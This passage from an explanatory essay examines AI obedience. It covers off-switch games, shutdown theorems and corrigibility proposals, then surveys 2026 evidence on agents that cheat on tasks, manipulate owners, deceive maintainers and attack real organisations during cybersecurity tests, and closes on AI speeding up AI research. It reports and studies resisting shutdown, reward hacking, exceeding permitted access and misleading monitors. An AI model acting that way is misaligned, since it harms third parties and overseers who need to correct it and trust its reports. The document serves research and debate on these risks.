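People make mistakes, though, and a simplified version of the game shows how much those mistakes matter. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the person misjudges it with probability *e*. Suppose also that *p* is at least one half, so the robot has no reason to switch itself off.

- Acting immediately is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which comes to 20*p* − 10.
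- If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead with probability *p*(1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability (1 − *p*)*e*. Deferring is therefore worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to 10*p* − 10*e*.

Deferring is better only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. So the robot defers only to somebody who makes fewer mistakes than it does.

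| Robot's confidence (*p*) | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time | Human error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

The person's judgment and the robot's devotion to her are the same in every row. The robot stops deferring to her because it has become more confident. Obedience that depends on doubt therefore weakens as a machine learns, even if nothing goes wrong with its goals.

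Higher stakes make a robot keep deferring even when it is more confident. If a bad action lost 1,000 points instead of 10, a robot that was 99.9 per cent sure would still defer to a person who was wrong up to about 9 per cent of the time. Burdensome oversight has the opposite effect. A perfect judge improves the result by only 10(1 − *p*), which is 4 points at *p* = 0.6 but half a point at *p* = 0.95, so a confident robot will act without asking if asking causes even a slight delay. Gwern's trading firm, with its slow human reviewer, is in roughly this position.

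If the robot's confidence is justified, its disobedience benefits the person, who gets 9 points instead of 8.5 in the fourth row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that believes it is right 95 per cent of the time, and is right only 60 per cent of the time, will act alone and deliver 2 points when deferring would have delivered 5. It will also have stopped consulting the person who could have corrected it. Developers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because too much doubt makes it less useful. In the researchers' simulations, its usefulness fell more steeply as doubt increased when it had more actions to choose from.

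The game also makes the very generous assumption that the robot wants only to benefit the person. A robot with some other goal has much less reason to care about her veto. Even a well-meaning robot may find other ways to learn what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in that case it might disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

### Mistaken orders and private information

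Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a person's orders and gradually learns from them what she wants. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it can serve her better by working out her preferences and sometimes disobeying her. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were already the best choice and her orders no longer affected what it did.

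But the robot may have misunderstood what its owner cares about. Suppose a cleaning robot considers speed and cost but has no concept of noise. If she says "vacuum later" because she is trying to get a baby to sleep, the robot will interpret this as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots missing a feature like this disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that blindly obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did well.

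They also tried a kind of probation, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and records how many its own method would have led it to follow. If it would have followed too few, its model of the person is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. They advise aiming eventually for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and erring on the side of obedience until then. This seems sensible, but somebody has to decide when the probation ends, and the robot's own confidence is a poor guide to that.

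In both models, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant can tell which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

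| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, she has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse if she has the old system and agree if she has the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

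An assistant that can tell its owner everything it has observed can always safely defer to her. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving her somewhat more information, or letting the assistant send her a limited message, sometimes makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less. A system far more capable than its owner would presumably know a great deal that it couldn't explain to her in the time available, so partial communication may be the only option.

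### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley drops the assumption that the machine shares its owner's goals. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such an agent is hard to design. In these theorems, an agent's "preferences" are patterns in its choices, and it needn't have feelings about them.

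According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The theorem has six conditions, most of them modest. For example, the agent has to think at least one step ahead and favour better odds of an outcome it prefers. The most disputed condition is that the agent cares only about results and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

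An agent with no preference about the button would escape this theorem, but the second theorem explains why a useful agent will rarely lack one. Thornley imagines an AI that discovers facts. It may run for a short or a long time before shutdown, and may find from zero to five facts in either case. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If its preferences are also consistent and complete, so that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally, then each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run, because the agent values no two long runs equally. The agent must therefore have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, and in each of those it has a reason to influence the button.

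The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control the shutdown button. But an agent that never gives up anything now for a larger gain later isn't much use. Thornley's fact-finder ought to prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it does, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and find the 101.

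One response is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley thinks this can be only part of a solution. If developers penalise an agent for blocking the button, it may learn not to block it without learning that it also shouldn't build a decoy or use misleading arguments to talk people out of pressing the real one. Even a general dislike of interference might be too weak if the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

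Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would like to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent can likewise prefer to keep working but also prefer to stop if someone asks. An urgent request is also evidence that the person may have noticed a danger the agent missed. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorems as a forecast that AI will resist shutdown. It is less helpful to a developer who doesn't know whether training has produced an agent that cares what people ask. The point about evidence has the same weakness as the off-switch game, because a confident enough agent will conclude that the person is mistaken.

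Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness, so that the agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer five facts to three in a short run, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one, however many facts each contained. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game and argues that a safe AI needs both incomplete preferences and uncertainty about what people want.

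Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested Thornley's idea on simple agents. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button to make the game last longer. After training, they chose between shorter and longer games more or less at random, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they got. Thorstad objects that such an agent will pass up a longer game half the time, even if it contains vastly more coins. But some of that loss follows from what the owner wants, which is an agent that doesn't favor longer runs. She can extend a run herself if she sees that it would be worthwhile. The loss is serious mainly when she can't see this, or when the agent has to decide quickly.

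### Making correction the only aim

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the more radical proposal that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal (Potham and Harms, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, 2025). AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it. The AI would aim to empower a designated person or group, the "principal", to understand, guide and correct it. It would accept shutdown or new goals without resisting, report its own possible flaws without being asked, and seek advice before doing anything ambiguous or irreversible.

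This would avoid the main weakness of the off-switch game, in which the robot defers because the person might know better, so its deference fades as it learns. A purely corrigible AI would defer because its aim is to keep her able to correct it. If it is certain that she is making a mistake, it should tell her so and then let her make it. It would keep itself running only because it is her tool, and an order to shut down would override that. Harms wants correction to be the AI's single aim so that no other goal can outweigh it. Potham and Harms also hope that an AI that was only roughly corrigible would help people make it more so.

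The drawback is that the AI has no morals of its own. Potham and Harms wrote short stories to teach a model the behavior they want. In one, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They class this as a failure because the AI was pursuing something other than the principal's control. They also class an AI's refusal to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust as a failure. Agar, who wants a powerful AI to refuse a murderer's orders, would presumably find this alarming. Potham and Harms suggest certifying and auditing principals, and setting technical limits on some harmful actions no matter who orders them. But if those limits are part of the AI's own goals, staying open to correction is no longer its only aim.

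It is also unclear whether anyone could train such a system. Thornley's worry about narrow lessons still applies, since a model might learn to accept only the kinds of correction that came up in training. Harms himself now expects developers to run out of visible failures to fix long before an AI is thoroughly corrigible. He has also dropped his mathematical definition of empowerment after realising that an AI maximising it could have a reason to ruin the world. Potham and Harms set out a detailed plan for experiments but report no results, and essentially no empirical work had followed when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025.

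The goal of "empowering" someone is also hard to define, because clearly explaining a person's options and manipulating that person both change what they decide. A corrigible AI would have to tell the two apart, including in cases where people disagree about which is which.

### The Jeeves problem

*Jeeves Problem*, a short entry by Miller on the AI Alignment Forum, is mainly about manipulation. The name is a coincidence, as Miller isn't predicting that AI will be obedient. In Miller's scenario, people who control capital have AI servants to manage their affairs, and each pair of owner and AI competes with other pairs or with other AIs. A pair may do better if the AI manipulates its owner's choices, especially about how much to consume. If the AI is able and willing to do this, the owner has a Jeeves problem.

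Suppose two heirs each have $100 million and an AI that earns 7 per cent a year on it. The first heir spends 5 per cent of her fortune every year, so it grows by 2 per cent. The second wants to do the same, but her AI persuades her to spend only 1 per cent, so her fortune grows by 6 per cent. After thirty years the first has about $181 million and the second about $574 million. The second AI could have done this without refusing an order, by showing her the gloomier forecasts, praising her thrift, and mentioning expensive purchases only when she was in a bad mood. Customers who compare AIs by how fast their owners' fortunes grow will prefer the second one, so its developer may never learn that anything is wrong, or may not want to find out.

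Miller offers no evidence that any AI behaves like this, and some influence of this kind is just good advice. Many human financial advisers, for example, tell their clients to spend less. A reasonable test is whether the owner would still approve if she knew how the AI had persuaded her, but she can apply this test only if she finds out how it did.

An off switch doesn't help much here. In the off-switch game, the person's veto is valuable because it reflects what she wants independently of the robot. If the AI has already shaped what she wants, it can ask her permission every time and she will give it. She can still switch it off, but like the Roman with his Greek philosopher, she may no longer be the one making the decisions.

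## How reliably do current AI systems obey?

In independent tests from December 2026, the best AI agent cheated on fewer than one task in a hundred, and the worst cheated on most tasks. A few agents have behaved much worse outside such tests, attacking real organisations while trying to finish a cybersecurity exercise. Current systems are not capable enough to settle the arguments about superintelligence, but the results of developers' attempts to make them obedient are the most direct evidence available.

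### What developers ask for

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks its models to be purely obedient servants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, requires them to follow a "chain of command". Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes the order in an earlier version, in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. If a bank tells its chatbot to discuss only banking, a customer can't overrule the bank, and neither of them can overrule OpenAI's ban on helping with serious harm.

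OpenAI also doesn't want its models to act on their own idea of the good. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which the models should not pursue autonomously. Its rules forbid them to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives it more room to act on conscience. Claude should normally follow instructions from Anthropic, businesses that use it and users, but it may refuse a task it finds seriously unethical, even if Anthropic asks. It may not resist retraining or shutdown by lying, sabotaging its work or trying to escape. For now, Anthropic puts this rule above Claude's own ethical judgement, because training may have given Claude bad values that no one, including Claude, has noticed. Under these rules Jeeves could refuse to help with one of Bertie's schemes, but he would have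 to stop steering Bertie without telling him.

Agar's hope that a powerful AI would refuse a murderer's orders fits this document quite well, while Potham and Harms would count many of the refusals it permits as failures. Both companies are describing how they want their models to behave, though, and OpenAI concedes in the *Model Spec* that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### How often agents cheat

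Much of the evidence on obedience concerns "reward hacking", which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A coding agent does this if it edits a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The name comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for achieving results. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers must design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

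In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models. Its researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counted the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

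| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99% |

The right-hand column is simple arithmetic on Gray Swan's figures and assumes that cheating on one task doesn't affect the next.

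Differences in training probably explain the spread in cheating rates, because developers choose different tasks, rewards and corrections for broadly similar networks. Greater ability doesn't explain it, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the general ability ranking and are also among the models that cheat least. Rates also differ between models from the same company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as the newer Opus 5.5.

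Comparing finished products can't prove this, because any two differ in many ways at once. Anthropic has more direct evidence from its own training. When it added more exercises aimed at alignment, its models became less prone to a related fault, twisting evidence to justify what they were doing. It measured this with a test it had kept out of training. All this supports the weaker Jeeves view, that AI obeys if developers engineer it carefully, and counts against the idea that a capable model obeys automatically.

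The exact order near the top of Gray Swan's ranking means little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, whose model came first (PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* mentions the board seat). Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and publishes the results. It keeps the test items private, which sensibly stops developers from training on them but makes the work harder for outsiders to repeat.

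InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety. That would strengthen the market argument for obedience, because customers can avoid disobedient products only if they can identify them.

### Is it always cheating?

Some of this cheating may be a misunderstanding. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the task would evaluate "your ability to play chess" against a top chess program. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19, and never disclosed the engine in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition limiting "your own ability" to the model's own reasoning. In five further games, the model never used the engine, and it lost.

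Five games is a small sample, but the result is encouraging because the model accepted defeat once it had a clear rule. A model trained to use software might reasonably count software among its abilities, but its failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse.

Clear rules don't always work, however. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks and counted an action as cheating only if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI model it used to detect cheating may have missed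 some.

The same family of models can do very well on one test and very badly on another. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and one Claude model never took any. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a group that campaigns about the dangers of AI, cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of another benchmark. A cheating rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks. NIST similarly presents its own figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. Efroni tries to make cheating easier to detect by planting shortcuts in the tasks which a program can recognise automatically, though this only catches the planted ones.

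### The cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers seven test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each run, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to think the real targets were part of the simulation. It later withdrew this diagnosis and admitted it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

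Anthropic now blames two faults in the models. One is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

The evidence for biased reasoning comes from experiments on the recorded runs. Investigators restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited what it could see. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of the model, without the earlier part of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less well when it had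 a task to finish.

The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model correctly stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the scenario, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

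Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. This finding calls for caution because Anthropic was investigating its own products, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. As in LeCun's account of the Hugging Face break-in, nothing in the models' behavior looks like ambition. If anything, they pursued the assigned task too persistently.

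A separate incident in July 2026 involved more deception. UK AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge, as was its standard practice at the time. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to deceive the maintainer. Anthropic considered the behaviour severe, Arghire reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

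To find out why it happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the challenge as a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is the clearest evidence so far that an AI can understand what people want without acting on it. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

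Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence, even though the replay was a simulation and a model that suspected this arguably had no reason to hold back. They have a good case, because in the original incident, when the people were real, Mythos 5 also gave the excuse that it was in a simulation.

### Are newer models better?

Anthropic simulated its Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in the simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did much better, but they still behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time, which is a bad result.

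The reason for the improvement matters more than its size. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they more often recognised that they were being tested. Improved training should also make them behave better in use, but an improvement that depends on recognising tests might disappear outside them. Anthropic's results are consistent with both explanations. Its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

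OpenAI's models show a less steady trend. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in Gray Swan's ranking two months later. OpenAI may have fixed the fault, but a model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other, because Gray Swan's scenarios involve ordinary tasks, while UK AISI tested hacking with the model's cyber safeguards switched off.

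These tests are also a poor guide to the finished product because they lacked its safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But its newest method for reviewing a model's recorded reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

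### From tests to ordinary use

TechSpot reports that Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity except the seventh run. This low rate may be weak evidence that models obey, because a model can attack an outside organisation only if it has a working connection and some reason to look beyond its exercise, and in most of those runs it may have had neither. In the British test, where the connection was open, agents misbehaved in about 8 per cent of runs.

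Even an agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time will cheat about 8,000 times in a million tasks. The rate in everyday work may well be lower, because Gray Swan designs its scenarios to give agents an opportunity to cheat, and many ordinary tasks offer none.

User reports can show that failures also happen outside laboratories, but not how often. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43 per cent as overeagerness and 17 per cent as destructive actions. It rated 121 complaints as severe and about two-fifths as causing no real damage. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many successful tasks went unreported.

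METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller and more careful catalogue, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had been doing it.

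Most of these tests also involve one agent at a time, whereas customers increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the check. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A low cheating rate for a single agent may therefore be a poor guide to how a thousand of them behave together. In the Hugging Face break-in, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool a scoring program.

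Testers also have to think of the right situation in advance. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned of a related problem, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

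Projecting today's rates onto a much more capable system would be risky. UK AISI says that more capable models could do greater harm even if they cheated no more often, and could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. In the off-switch game, a robot with perfectly good intentions stopped deferring as it grew more confident, so good behaviour in a weaker model doesn't guarantee the same from its successor. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. A falling rate of detected cheating could mean that models are learning to respect limits or that they are learning which violations people notice, and these look the same as long as people can check the work.

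## Would the first developer of human-level AI gain a decisive advantage?

The first developer of human-level AI could well gain a large commercial lead, but dominating other countries would take several further steps. There is good evidence for only one of them: AI now seems to be speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. Nobody has shown that this can turn a head start of a few months into an overwhelming lead, or that the leader could use that lead before its rivals copied or attacked it.

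### From a head start to domination

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts this definition. This is a very demanding standard. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union took control of much of eastern Europe in those years. Perhaps the Americans could have dominated the world and chose not to, or perhaps a few dozen bombs weren't enough. Bostrom's definition depends on what the leader could do, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the United States had a decisive advantage.

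The argument that human-level AI would bring such an advantage has four steps:

1. An AI that can do most intellectual work can do AI research, so it speeds up the development of better AI.
2. Faster research turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability.
3. The leader converts its capability into economic or military power.
4. Rivals cannot catch up with the leader or stop it in time.

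Bostrom thought a lot depended on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, one project will probably finish before anyone else has properly started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably get there at around the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

### What is three months worth?

If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer who is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the capability of its rival, so the same lead gives a larger advantage when capability grows faster.

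| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a 1-month lead | Ratio with a 3-month lead | Ratio with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

If AI capability doubles every year, a developer with a three-month lead has a system 19 per cent more capable than its closest rival's, which might win it some customers. The same lead makes its system eight times as capable if capability doubles every month.

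These numbers are only illustrations. Capability has no natural unit, and a system that is eight times better on some measure doesn't give its owner eight times the power. The table also assumes that both developers improve at the same rate and that the one behind learns nothing from the one ahead.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain,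 and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of their case relies on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

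AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. A company could buy more chips, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. A new type of model could also speed up progress once, without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance now causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

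Outsiders can't check that guess very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, which surprised Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). He also mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it thinks it knows things its rivals don't.

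Doubling the pace of AI progress may require researchers to get ten times as much done, according to a rough estimate by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through greater computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal importance, progress on methods rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers need to do four to nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

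Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and she says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her model, if the computing power for experiments stays fixed, ten times as much research work improves methods only about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much only ten times as fast. Even a developer with brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for its experiments to run. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the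 next year, so this limit may not take effect soon. He also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to messier work.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

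The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made a statement that seems to conflict with this. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He meant that AI systems help researchers design, tune and debug their successors, and he did not claim that the process runs by itself. The two statements can both be true, because AI can help with many parts of a project without making the whole project much faster. Things may also have changed between October and late November. But the October report addressed whether overall progress had sped up, which is the question that matters here, and an executive discussing successful products has an obvious reason to make them sound impressive.

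METR's estimate is still far from the bottom row of the table. If capability used to double every 12 months, a developer with a three-month lead would have been 1.19 times as capable as its follower. At twice that pace, capability would double every six months and the ratio would be 1.41. At three times the pace, it would be 1.68. Progress would have to be twelve times as fast as before for the leader to be eight times as capable.

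Many experts think something like that could happen eventually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of them thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey was about technology in general, and most experts have no special insight into events that have never happened, but the results suggest that the bottom rows of the table aren't absurd.

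### How far ahead are the leaders?

The leading American developers are currently close together, judging by the models they have announced. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on its index of ability. A little over seven months earlier, Google's previous model above its small "Flash" class had scored 30. Google therefore gained about three points a month, and at that rate a five-point lead amounts to less than two months of progress. By mid-November, Anthropic was ahead of both companies.

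The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. If AI capability doubled every year, a six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, but if it doubled every month, the leader would be 64 times as capable. People who agree about the size of the American lead can therefore disagree about how much it matters, because they expect different rates of progress.

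These small gaps are hard to reconcile with METR's estimate for Anthropic. If Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in a year, a rival that started level and kept to the old pace should now be about a year behind. Perhaps Anthropic started from behind, or its rivals sped up as well. METR's lower figure for all developers would fit a mixture of the two. Public rankings may also miss part of Anthropic's lead. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, but didn't otherwise get faster. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

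Secret models also matter for the fourth step of the argument, because rivals can respond only to a lead they know about. A developer that uses its best model internally for months before selling it gives them less warning.

### Copying and stealing

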